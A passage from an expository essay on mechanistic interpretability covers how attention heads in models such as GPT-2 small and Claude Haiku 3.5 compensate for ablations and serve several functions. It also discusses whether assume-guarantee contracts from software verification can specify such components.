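The proposition covers only scores based on the three facts in its definition. Other measurements on the intact model can reveal a backup. In GPT-2 small, the known backups give the correct name 19% of their attention on average, compared with 3% for other heads. Ranking heads by their attention to the correct name alone gives an AUC of 0.96, slightly higher than that of conditional co-ablation. This ranking works because researchers already know what a name mover attends to, which they would first have to find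 out for an unfamiliar task.

Reading the weights might also reveal a backup. In the toy network, the term (1 − q)b is always in the formula, so anyone who could read the formula would see the backup. For trained networks, Ahmad and colleagues found that weights give some indication of how strongly a component will respond.

Measuring pairs of components can also help detect backups without removing anything. In the toy network, the output changes with b at a rate of (1 − q)w. This rate is zero in the intact network, where q = 1, but grows as soon as q falls below 1. Erramilli describes how to measure such changes using second derivatives. The approach would fail for a backup that stayed completely inactive until most of the primary set's output was gone.

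Other inputs may also activate the backup. If q is 0 on some ordinary text, the backup works there in the intact network, so a standard ablation will detect it. Mueller recommends inserting high activations into inactive components as well as ablating active ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tried something similar by running GPT-2 small on a sentence with three unrelated names and restoring one head's output from the normal sentence. The four backups that behave most like name movers ranked between 4th and 12th of the 144 heads in this test, but between 15th and 128th when the researchers ablated heads in the normal sentence.

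Restoring heads can also understate their role. Heads that detect the repeated name ranked much lower under this test, because restoring one of them has little effect unless the heads that use its output are also working normally.

### The cost of testing sets of components

Conditional co-ablation takes little compute once someone has chosen the primary set. On one GPU, ranking every head took about six seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for Llama-3.1-8B. The set need not be complete, since removing just one of the three name movers still gave an AUC of 0.94. Adding four unrelated heads to the set did more harm, reducing the AUC to 0.74.

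If nobody knows which set to remove, the search quickly becomes impractical. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 sets of three, and about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of any size. At the speeds Gong and colleagues report, trying every set of three as the primary set would take about 16 days for GPT-2 small and roughly a thousand years for the 1,024-head Llama model.

If only a few interactions matter, researchers can find them with fewer tests by altering many components at once. Erramilli demonstrated this on an artificial system with 64 components. Of the 2,080 possible terms for single components and pairs, only four were not zero, and 64 to 72 combined tests were enough to identify them. Interactions in trained networks may be less simple. In GPT-2 small, a three-way interaction of about 0.3 logits among the name movers, backups and negative heads remained after Erramilli had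 accounted for all three pairs of groups.

Researchers also cannot safely test large sets of components in place of small ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the name-mover circuit reduced performance by 4.75 logits, while ablating all 144 heads reduced it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped when the circuit was present but pushed the output towards the wrong name when it was absent. Removing a large set can therefore do less damage than removing a smaller set within it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a related problem, in which removing any single component breaks a circuit but removing several together leaves it working. Someone who tested only single removals would wrongly conclude that every component was necessary.

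A better algorithm may not remove this difficulty in general. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many problems of finding circuits in multilayer perceptrons are NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Many are also hard to approximate. These are worst-case results, so the problems may be easier for particular trained networks. Some less demanding problems can be solved efficiently, such as finding a circuit that is sufficient for a behaviour and identifying one component without which it would no longer be sufficient, even if other components in the circuit are unnecessary.

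## Attention heads that do different work in different contexts

A head's role can change with the text even without ablation. Head 10.2 in GPT-2 small is a known backup name mover, so on sentences about Mary and John it does little until other heads are ablated. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) found that on other text it copies digits from earlier in the text, as in a run of captions like "Image 2/8" and "Image 5/8". It also helps predict the random-looking characters at the end of a link.

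When a head behaves differently on different text, the consequences for local reasoning depend on why. The head may have several unrelated functions, in which case its description needs several cases. It may have one general function that merely looks different from one context to the next, in which case one description is enough, if anyone can state it. Or several heads may carry out a function together, each showing only part of it, in which case no description of a single head will capture the function.

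### Heads with several unrelated functions

An early example, from 2023, is head 1.4 in a small transformer with four attention layers and no MLP layers. Researchers classified its attention at about 5 million positions in web text and code. Most often it attended to the few tokens just before the current one, but it also showed many other patterns, and a large share of its attention fitted none of the categories. They then wrote prompts that brought out three of its behaviours. To test whether the model relied on each one, they forced the head to attend only to the marker at the start of the text.

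| Behaviour | What the head attends to | Correct top prediction, intact | Correct top prediction, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | The token after an earlier copy of the current token | 93% | 25% |
| Indentation | An earlier line break with deeper indentation | 100% | 4% |
| Previous token | The token just before the current one | 100% | 80% |

The 80% in the last row understates the damage, because the average probability of the right token fell from 0.87 to 0.40. In all three sets of prompts, ablating the head seriously hurt performance only at the position where the behaviour should occur. The head therefore does three kinds of useful work, although the experiment doesn't show how its weights do this.

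In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found a similar mixture in a larger model. Successor heads advance a series by one step, such as from "Monday" to "Tuesday" or from "first" to "second". They occur in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models, and researchers can identify them from their weights. A head counts as a successor head if, for more than half the items in a list of numbers, days, months and letters, it raises the next item's score more than that of any other item in the series.

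The best successor head in Pythia-1.4B also completes acronyms. For example, it helps to predict "MR" after "Medical Research Council Technology (". Gould and colleagues measured how much the head improved the model's predictions on ordinary text and sorted the improvement into four categories: succession, acronyms, copying, and predicting a later item that isn't the next one. Succession accounted for 38% of the improvement, and 29% fitted none of the four categories.

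Predicting a later item may not be a separate function from succession, because the head's weights generally favour later items over earlier ones. Acronyms are harder to explain as a side effect of succession. The context does not always determine whether the head is performing succession or completing an acronym, since both "Second" and "FLC" are possible continuations after "the First Limited Corporation,".

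Kissane and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to estimate how common such heads are. Sparse autoencoders approximate a layer's output as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of thousands. A person can often label a feature from the passages where it is active. For each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, the researchers examined the ten features with the most weight in that head. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different tasks.

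The 90% figure is rough because ten features are a small sample, the labels depend on human judgement, and an autoencoder can learn misleading features. Kissane and colleagues also checked head 10.2 without autoencoders. They wrote one set of texts that require copying digits and another that require completing links, then ablated each head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating head 10.2 hurt performance most on both sets.

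The number of functions a head has also depends on how finely one divides them. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attended while the model read novels, and sorted the attention into twelve operations, such as looking at the previous token or at an earlier copy of the current one. Only one head devoted nearly all its attention to a single operation. The median head gave its main operation 23%, excluding attention to tokens that heads attend to by default when they have nothing to contribute. But when Oskin merged the twelve operations into four families, 191 heads devoted nearly all their attention to one family. The study measured where heads attended, not how they affected the output, so it can't confirm the 90% figure, but it does show how much such a figure can depend on the categories.

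### A closer look at heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

Most of the evidence so far is from 2023 and 2024 and from small models. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined heads in a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The paper's tool collects passages on which a head is most active and breaks the head's attention into pairs of features, one from the position that attends and one from the position it attends to.

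Earlier work had found that one of the heads helps the model track the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that it also joins up pieces of text that the tokenizer splits. In "interpretability" it attends from "ability" to "interpret", and in "1776" it attends from "776" to "1". These three behaviours covered most of the passages they looked at. The head's internal vectors also formed a separate cluster for each behaviour, which makes it less likely that the head treats them all as one. Luger and colleagues consider this good evidence but not a proof. A stronger test would be to build three heads, one for each behaviour, and check whether together they reproduce the original.

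When Luger and colleagues tried every year from 1000 to 1999 in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. They do not know why. The tokenizer splits all of these years in the same way, and nothing in the passages or the feature pairs suggested an exception. A specification with separate cases could handle a head with three functions, but anyone who wrote the case for years from examples would have been wrong about 13 of them, and would have had to try every year to find the mistake.

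The answer-selection head is different. Earlier work had studied it on multiple-choice questions, where it attends to the correct option and copies that option's label. The passages that activated it most included a sentiment-classification task and a dialogue between two speakers, but no multiple-choice questions. The head's vectors formed a continuous cloud with no clusters.

In each example that Luger and colleagues analysed, the head copied whatever the attended token stored. It attended to that token by matching a feature for "this is the relevant content" with a feature for being about to produce that content, but both features differed from example to example. To find out whether the head processes these different features similarly, the researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's weights and looked for other features that ended up nearby. The nearest ones also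 marked various kinds of relevant content, although they point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream. When the researchers did the same with the line-width head's features for years, the nearest features were all about years.

Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single function, which is roughly to find the content the model is about to repeat. They aren't fully convinced, because that description is too vague to check against new examples. A precise description of the head's behavior on multiple-choice questions would be easier to test but would leave out most of what the head does.

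Some general functions are easier to state, such as that of an induction head, which completes a repeated pattern by attending to whatever followed the earlier occurrence. It need not match exact words. In one poem, a head in Haiku 3.5 attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", matching the line endings by sound. It then copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. Other heads match words across languages, or the first item of one list with the first item of another. Someone who saw only a few of these contexts could easily mistake one function for several.

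Luger and colleagues only partly understand the last head they studied, which they call a same-set suppression head. It attends mostly between names of places and people, but not between names that obviously belong together. They tested it on 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said all were in the same country, although one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. This happens because the head's weights take the vectors for a country and its cities, which point in somewhat similar directions in the residual stream, and turn them in opposing directions, which lowers the attention between them.

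The rule is much harder to recognise on ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had moved information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. With other African countries, it mostly stayed well above that, at a median of 0.27. This behaviour is consistent with the rule for cities, but nobody could predict it from the words alone. A description of this head, or an assumption about it in a contract, would have to refer to what earlier components wrote to the stream.

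### Heads that keep their function on new tasks

Other work has found heads whose roles are more stable than these examples suggest. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares indirect object identification with a task about coloured objects in GPT-2 medium. In the second task, the prompt gives one worked example, then lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one of them. The tasks look different, but both require the model to pick one of several words in the text and copy it. Of the 32 most important heads in the two circuits, 25 (78%) were the same. The circuits also largely shared the heads that copy the answer.

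The main difference was in the inhibition heads, which stop the copying heads from attending to the wrong name. On the coloured-objects task, these heads were active but attended to all the colours, including the right one. Replacing their outputs improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%. Merullo and colleagues then forced three inhibition heads and a negative name mover to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the intervention caused no new mistakes. The copying heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the answer.

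On both tasks, the inhibition heads steered the copying heads away from certain words, but this helped only when the inhibition heads attended to the right words. Describing their role as "helps choose the correct answer" would therefore be accurate on only one task, while a description of how their output affects the copying heads would be accurate on both.

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the original name circuit in GPT-2 small on sentences where its supposed algorithm should fail. That algorithm discards any repeated name, so the paper added a remark that Mary was happy to the usual sentence, making both names occur twice. GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" about 89% of the time, although its average logit difference fell from 3.48 to 2.12, and to 1.23 when a third "Mary" was added.

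When Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit again for these sentences, they found the same 26 heads. The only difference was that the additional mentions of "Mary" added connections to the original 110, 10 for the second mention and 10 more for the third. The heads that detect repetition now detected both names, so some of the inhibition suppressed the right answer, which explains why the model did worse even though no head had changed its function. The new circuits reproduced just under 80% of the model's logit difference, so other components probably contribute.

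The study also shows how an experiment can make a head appear to have changed. The original circuit, with everything outside it ablated, did much better than the full model on the altered sentences, reaching a logit difference of 3.17 with three mentions of "Mary". The ablation had cut off the extra mentions of "Mary", so the circuit detected only the repetition of "John". In the full model, head 8.6 divided its attention about equally between the two repeated names, but in the isolated circuit, where its input was different, it strongly favoured "John".

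Reuse may be less common across more tasks and models. Merullo and colleagues note that a known circuit for comparing numbers in GPT-2 small shares almost no heads or behaviours with the name circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits for different tasks mostly share MLP layers, while attention heads appear mainly in the parts specific to one task. Induction heads seem to be an exception. In Pythia-1B, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) places every head labelled as an induction head in the core that circuits for different kinds of input share.

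*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compares heads that help to distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words in two models. The heads in the 410-million-parameter model were much less sensitive to a word's position and part of speech than those in the 14-million-parameter model. A comparison of only two models is at most weak evidence that heads in larger models have more general functions.

### Remembered facts and information in the prompt

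Role labels for attention heads have been least reliable in studies of conflicts between what a model remembers and what its prompt states. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) divided the important heads into "memory heads", which support the remembered answer, and "context heads", which support the one in the prompt. It proposed that the two groups may be mutually exclusive.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested this with two kinds of false prompt. The simple kind gives a wrong capital for a country and then asks for the capital. The other kind supports the wrong answer with a coherent paragraph of invented evidence. In Gemma-2b, they found the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the wrong answer on the simple prompts, then removed the same heads on the other prompts. The table gives the change in that probability.

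| Head removed | Simple false statement | Coherent false paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15.6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9.3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13.5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Heads 9.3 and 13.5 worked against the prompt's answer in one case and supported it in the other. Li and colleagues conclude that the same heads carry both remembered facts and information from the prompt, and that their role depends on what earlier layers have written to the residual stream.

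The second part of that conclusion goes a little beyond the table, which lists total effects. A head can write much the same thing in both cases and still have opposite effects on the answer if later components respond to it differently. The answer's starting probability also matters. Removing almost any layer made the remembered answer more likely when the prompt contained a coherent false paragraph, and less likely when it contained no false information. With the false paragraph, the remembered answer had a probability of only about 0.03, so it had far more room to rise than to fall.

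The cause of the reversal matters little to anyone who wants to control the model. Removing a head because of its label may backfire on a slightly different prompt, as *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) points out. Combining interventions is risky too. Li and colleagues raised the probability of the answer they wanted from 0.03 to 0.24 with the three best interventions, but only to 0.14 with the ten best. Their own method uses only heads whose effect has the same sign for every kind of conflict they tested. The existence of such heads suggests that some roles are stable, but researchers still have to test a label on varied prompts before trusting it.

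### Functions spread over several heads

The heads in a layer add their outputs together, so training mostly constrains the sum. Suppose a layer has to write x + y, where x and y serve two different tasks. One head might write x and another y. But the first head could also write x − y and the second 2y, and the rest of the network would receive the same vector. In that case neither head has a clean function, and ablating the second one would leave x − y rather than x.

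*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* studies this problem in a controlled setting, using transformers that learn to track several independent quantities, so the correct computation is known in advance. Some heads specialised in one quantity, some shared a quantity with other heads, and others contributed to several. Individual heads could look meaningless even when their sum carried out the predicted computation precisely. The arrangement depended partly on the number of heads and on how training went.

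It is harder to establish whether this happens in real language models. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of factual recall, grew out of a search for examples that left the question open. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found indirect evidence in *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary results from Anthropic. They trained a replacement for an attention layer, letting each of the replacement's features use a mixture of heads, and compared it with a version that tied each feature to a single head. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features were harder to interpret. A related experiment suggested that some functions also span more than one layer.

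*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) adds weaker evidence that heads do different work in different contexts. It divides the weights that determine where heads attend into simpler pieces, and most of these pieces have some weight in every head of their layer. But a piece having weight in a head doesn't prove that the head contributes to that piece's function.

Luger and colleagues still suspect that heads share functions, and there is statistical evidence that single heads are poor units of analysis. But they know of no confirmed example of a shared function in a real language model. Such an example would be a behaviour that makes no sense in any single head but becomes clear when one views several together. The heads that handle line breaks cooperate, but they don't count because each can be understood by itself.

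### Replacing heads with finer units

One reply is that heads are the wrong unit to describe. They are convenient because the architecture defines them, but each head need not have a single function. Luger and colleagues explain why a head can serve several functions more easily than a neuron can. A neuron always writes along the same direction, so if it is active for two unrelated reasons, later components need other neurons to distinguish them. A head can write in many directions and use separate ones for separate functions, so later components can distinguish the functions from that head's output alone.

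This suggests that one could split a head by the directions it reads and writes. *Beyond Components* (2025) does so with singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into independent directions ordered by strength. In name mover 9.6, it attributes three functions to different directions: separating meanings, marking important entities and starting a sequence. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses similar directions to place heads in a continuous space, partly because single labels do not suit heads with several functions.

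A sparse feature doesn't have to correspond to a single head. Kissane and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the combined output of all heads in a layer, so a feature can draw on several heads and a head can contribute to many features. The features also revealed differences between heads that had seemed redundant. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 in GPT-2 small are both induction heads, but the features of 5.1 suggested that it needs a longer match than 5.5 does. The researchers confirmed this by changing a word in repeated phrases so that only the last word before the prediction still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

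Features also clarified the name circuit's signal about the position of the repeated name. They suggested that the signal depends on whether that name came before or after "and", which the heads' role descriptions had not shown. Kissane and colleagues altered the names, added text at the start and changed the distance between the two mentions. As long as the order around "and" stayed the same, 93% of the logit difference remained. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", 43% remained.

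Features of an attention layer's output describe what the layer writes, but not why its heads attended where they did. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this with Lorsa, a method that trains a new attention layer to reproduce the original's output from the same input. The new layer has thousands of small attention units, each of which writes along a single direction. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads of a layer, with only 64 active on any token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 units replace 32 heads, with 128 active.

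Lorsa separates functions that ordinary attention heads combine. In Pythia-160M, for example, it has separate units for acronyms and for the next number in a series, two functions that Gould and colleagues found together in one head of a larger Pythia model. About a quarter of Lorsa's units each perform a function that is spread over several of the original heads. One such unit predicts "you" when an earlier phrase containing that word recurs, and it corresponds almost equally to two heads.

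Units for arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B show how such pieces can combine. For "36+62=", three units respond to the first number. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, another for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. One can describe each unit and check the description, which is rarely possible for a whole head.

Groups of 64 or 128 units share the weights that determine where they attend, so the units are not fully independent. When He and colleagues gave the units simpler attention weights of their own, they reproduced the original output much less accurately. Most of the units are never active. The method treats one layer at a time, so it can't recover a function that spans several layers. It also leaves some of the original output unexplained. Its errors tend to occur on the same tokens and in the same directions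 as those of sparse autoencoders, so both methods seem to miss some of the same structure.

Luger and colleagues raise another objection, which applies to both Lorsa and sparse autoencoders. If every unit can write along only one direction, a general function such as copying has to be split into many units. He and colleagues, for example, list separate units for induction on last names, on abbreviations and in Italian text. Splitting heads this finely avoids combining unrelated functions, but it can also break up a single function that has a short description. The answer-selection head might be harder to use as thousands of precise units than as one head with a vague description.

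The biggest remaining gap is explaining what determines where a head attends. Jermyn and colleagues tried to break this down into pairs of features, one for the attending position and one for the attended position, but they could not reproduce the original attention accurately with a reasonable number of active pairs. They suspect the pairs may have been too simple, because each side could represent only one direction.

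These replacements are also approximations. In GPT-2 small, Kissane and colleagues measured how much the model's predictions worsen when one layer's attention output is set to zero, and found that their features recover 76% to 99% of that loss, depending on the layer. Findings about the features or units apply to the original network only to the extent that they reproduce it, and the part they miss may matter on the inputs that a guarantee needs to cover.

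## Which component specifications survive compensation and role changes

Self-repair and context-dependent heads suggest an argument against specifying a network one component at a time. None of the studies discussed so far sets it out in full, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. A component's contract needs a guarantee that stays the same wherever its assumption holds.
2. Components of a language model change what they do when someone removes other components, or when the prompt changes.
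3. So no component of a language model has a fixed contract.

A contract must, by definition, provide a stable guarantee, but there is plenty of evidence that components change what they do. In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 subtracts less when the name movers are missing, and head 10.2 copies digits in one text and completes links in another.

The conclusion still doesn't follow, because the argument uses "what a component does" in two senses. Researchers who report that a head changed mean that it wrote a different vector or had a different effect on the answer. A contract concerns the relation between the head's input and its output, which cannot change while the weights are frozen, because the head is a fixed function of the residual stream at its own position and all earlier ones. McGrath and colleagues define ablation accordingly, as replacing the ablated component's function with a constant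 while leaving every other function in the network identical.

For the components that remain, an ablated network is another environment, which a contract may or may not cover. Suppose a backup head's contract assumes that the name movers have written a name, and guarantees that the head then adds almost nothing. Ablating the name movers makes the assumption false, so the head can become active without violating its contract. A real violation would prove that the contract was wrong from the start, not that the head had changed.

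### Why a copy of the weights is not enough

A critic can reply that this defence is too easy, because a copy of any component's weights is a fixed and perfectly accurate specification of it. For one attention head in GPT-2 small, the copy would contain about 197,000 numbers and would not help anyone understand the head better.

The reply is right that a fixed contract always exists, so the question is whether there is a short one with an assumption that people can check without working through every earlier component. This seems to vary by component. The contract for copy suppression fits in a sentence. But nobody has yet identified the signal that activates most backup heads, and the same-set suppression head in Claude Haiku 3.5 responded to information that an earlier head had moved to the word "a".

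Software verification offers some help with finding assumptions. For a finite-state component and a property, there is always a weakest assumption, which admits every environment where the property holds and excludes all others. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu describe a procedure that proposes an assumption, checks it, and uses each counterexample to improve the next proposal. It stops once it can prove or disprove the property, and its assumption never has more states than the weakest one. But the weakest assumption can be long, and the procedure describes a component's environment as sequences of actions from a finite list, which is poorly suited to a residual stream of several hundred numbers.

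### An example with three components

An invented network shows how a contract can hold throughout self-repair. A primary head P adds r to the score of the correct answer, where r is normally 2. A suppressor N adds −0.5r, cancelling half of P's contribution. A backup B adds max(0, 1 − r), which is zero until r falls below 1. The output is the sum of these three contributions.

| State of P | P adds (r) | N adds | B adds | Output |
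|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Halved | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Removed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Removing P leaves the output unchanged, although P's direct effect was 2. Half of the repair comes from N, which no longer subtracts anything, and half from B. Halving P lowers the output more than removing it does, because N makes up only half of the loss and B does not yet respond.

The rules for N and B are the same in every row. Put together, they give

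output = r − 0.5r + max(0, 1 − r).

For r between 0 and 1 this equals 1 − 0.5r, which falls from 1 to 0.5. For r between 1 and 2 it equals 0.5r, which rises back to 1. The output is therefore at least 0.5 for every r from 0 to 2. The proof needs only the two rules and P's guarantee that r stays between 0 and 2, so it holds whether P is intact, damaged or absent. Fixed contracts still establish a fact about the whole network, even though the network repairs itself completely when P is removed.

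### Input-output rules, role descriptions and claims of importance

People make at least three kinds of statement about components, and some hold up much better than others in this example. Each kind is common in the literature, but this division is not standard.

"N adds −0.5r" is an input-output rule. It relates what a component writes to what it reads, and it holds in all three rows.

The role descriptions "N opposes the correct answer" and "B contributes nothing" are both true of the intact network. Once P is removed, N no longer opposes the correct answer, and B supplies all of it.

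"Removing P makes no difference" is a claim of importance. It is true if one removes all of P from the intact network, but if B is already gone, removing P lowers the output from 1 to 0. The truth of the claim therefore depends on N, on B and on how much of P one removes, although P is the only component named in it.

Researchers have called head 10.7 in GPT-2 small a negative name mover. It also behaves as an anti-induction head, which opposes the continuation of a repeated sequence. One could even call it a calibration head, since McDougall and colleagues found that removing its direct effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident. Their copy-suppression rule covers the first two behaviours and may explain the third. Head 10.7 scored highest of all the model's heads both for suppression on the name sentences and for anti-induction on repeated random tokens. Random tokens contain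 no grammar and no indirect objects, so the head's function cannot be specific to the name task. McDougall and colleagues conclude more generally that a component can appear to use a task-specific algorithm when it is carrying out a broader pattern.

Ahmad and colleagues read from the weights of a neuron in Llama-3-8B that its output lowers the scores of "lie", "lies" and "lying" when its activation is positive. This description depends only on the weights, so no experiment on other components can change it. But the neuron's contribution to the correct true-or-false verdict rose from −0.10 in the intact model to +0.25 when they pushed the model's main truth neuron well past the opposite of its normal value. They warn that a label read from the weights describes what a component writes and gives no information about its causal role.

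Role descriptions remain useful if they specify the task they came from. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, fit an adjustable gate to every head in a model and label each head facilitating, interfering or irrelevant according to its effect on performance. Each label describes a head's role on one dataset and may not hold on another, as with the "memory heads" that turned out to support the prompt's answer on slightly different prompts.

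Fixing everything a claim of importance depends on can also make it precise. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) examines whether each connection in a small circuit is necessary under a specified kind of ablation, over a declared set of 1,280 prompts. The result holds as long as the weights don't change, but it concerns the whole circuit and can't be established from one component. McGrath and colleagues raise the related question of whether the layer that produced an answer is responsible for it, or the layers that would have produced it otherwise. They suggest that philosophical work on actual causation might help. Contracts don't require settling this question, because a guarantee about outputs doesn't specify which layer is responsible for them.

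So input-output rules are the kind that survives, at least in principle, but it is less clear whether trained components have rules that are exact enough. Copy suppression is the best candidate, but it has exceptions. By the weight test described earlier, a guarantee that the attended token is among the ten that head 10.7 lowers most would be false for about 7,700 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. A weaker guarantee, that the token is among the 5% lowered most, holds for 98.9% of the vocabulary and leaves fewer than 600 exceptions, which one could list.

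The test also assumes that the head attends to a single position, and that the vector there carries information about a single token. Real residual streams rarely satisfy that, which may partly explain why the figure on real text was only 78%. The rule also doesn't specify how strongly the head suppresses, so it can be correct about the direction of an effect and still be useless for a bound. In the invented network, knowing only that N cancels between none and all of r would lower the guaranteed output from 0.5 to 0.

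### The cost of relating components to each other

The contracts for N and B both refer to r, which is P's output. Stand-alone contracts would give only each component's range: P adds between 0 and 2, N between −1 and 0, and B between 0 and 1. These ranges hold however much of P is left, but adding their lowest values proves only that the output is at least −1. The output would equal −1 only if P and B added nothing while N subtracted 1, and that combination cannot occur.

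| What the contracts relate | Range they prove for the output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 to 3 |
| N and B to each other, but not to P | −1 to 3 |
| Only N to P | 0 to 2 |
| Only B to P | 0 to 2 |
| Both N and B to P | 0.5 to 1 |

If the example is any guide, compensation hinders local reasoning because it makes the outputs of different components depend on one another. Contracts that omit this dependence are still true, but they are too weak to prove much.

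Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) met the same problem in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, where they tried to prove facts about a network from Audi that reads camera images and suggests where a car should go next. Recording the smallest and largest value of each neuron was often not enough. In some cases they also had to record the smallest and largest difference between the values of neighbouring neurons, which rules out some combinations of values that never occur.

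Researchers have developed theory about this for ReLU networks, whose neurons compute max(0, x), as B does. The methods that need less computation bound each neuron's output with straight lines based on its own input, and ignore how neurons depend on each other. This is enough for the invented network because only one component is nonlinear. Knowing that B is at least 0 and at least 1 − r already gives the bound of 0.5.

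It can fail with more nonlinear components, and Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that considering neurons jointly does not fully solve the problem. In their example, the first part of a network can output the pair (2, 0) or (0, 2), but never (1, 1). The second part computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1| from the pair, and the result is at least 1 for every pair that can occur. The methods they study describe the possible pairs by a convex region, which contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A region that includes (2, 0) and (0, 2) must therefore include (1, 1), where the result is 0. So no such method that works layer by layer can prove a lower bound above 0, even if it considers all the neurons of a layer together. For other networks, the error can be arbitrarily large.

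Relating neurons to each other is also slow, so *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) relates only a few, using rules of thumb to find neurons whose separate bounds are too loose. The choice of neurons matters because, as the table shows, relating N and B to each other doesn't help unless one of them is related to P.

The example omits the fact that N cannot read r separately from P, because a transformer's residual stream gives it only a sum. If another head writes s along the same direction, N will add −0.5(r + s). Its rule still correctly describes how it responds to its input, but using the rule now requires a bound on what every earlier component writes along that direction. Capucci and Myers require a separate certificate for the connections between components, showing that the components' guarantees, together with the assumption about the system's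 outside input, imply each component's assumption. This is a modest task in a program where each routine calls two or three others, but it is harder in a transformer, where a head is connected to every component in the layers before it.

So the contracts can stay fixed while the work of connecting them grows to involve most of the network. How serious this is depends on how many components matter to each rule. The evidence on self-repair suggests the number may be large, because the neurons that compensate for a head vary with the text, and a contract that tied the head to all of them would need to mention a great many.

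### Contracts with separate cases

Heads that do different work on different text raise a problem that software engineers know well. An aircraft's control software has to behave one way when landing and another way when climbing. Champion, Gurfinkel and colleagues, in *CoCoSpec*, extend contracts with "modes", each of which pairs a condition with a guarantee that applies when the condition holds. One of their examples is a stopwatch with a start/stop button and a reset button. Its contract assumes that nobody presses both at once, and guarantees that the count is never negative. It then has three modes:

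- If someone presses reset, the count is 0.
- If nobody presses reset and the watch is on, the count goes up by 1.
- If nobody presses reset and the watch is off, the count stays the same.

Formally, this is a single ordinary contract whose guarantee includes a list of if-then statements. A head with several functions can also have a fixed contract. The small-transformer head that handled repeated sequences, indentation and previous tokens would have one mode for each, and its change of behaviour between texts would be part of the specification. *CoCoSpec* is about control software, so applying it to attention heads is an extrapolation, but nothing in the logic prevents this.

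It is difficult to specify the conditions under which each mode applies. Champion and colleagues require a check that at least one mode applies in every situation the assumptions allow. If the check fails, the contract is incomplete. An author who wants to leave a case open should add a mode for it with no guarantee, so that the gap is visible.

For most heads that open mode would be large. Much of what even the best-studied successor head does fits no known category. Any proof that uses such a head has to allow for whatever it might write in the open mode. However, an attention head cannot write an arbitrarily long vector. Normalisation limits the length of the vectors it reads, and its attention weights add up to one, so the head's learned weights alone imply a limit on the length of its output in every mode. This limit is probably far too loose to prove which answer a model will give.

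Sometimes people can state the condition in words but not as a property of vectors. For example, nobody can write "the road bends strongly to the right" as a formula over millions of pixels. Cheng and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise this property from neurons near the network's output, then proved facts about all the neuron values that the classifier accepts. If the classifier misses some images that have the property, the guarantee holds only with a certain probability. For some properties, such as whether there was traffic in the next lane, the classifier barely beat chance, presumably because the late layers had discarded that information. One could try the same for a head by training a classifier on its input to recognise, say, text that calls for copying digits, but the classifier's mistakes would carry over into the contract.

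Conditions can also overlap. *Pacti* (2023), a paper on contracts for system design, combines two contracts by requiring each guarantee to hold whenever its own assumption does, so both apply if both assumptions are met. The successor head that also completes acronyms could not meet both guarantees on texts where the next item in a series and an acronym are both reasonable continuations, because it cannot raise each of them more than the other. Whoever writes the specification would have to narrow the conditions or settle for a weaker guarantee, such as that the head raises at least one of the two.

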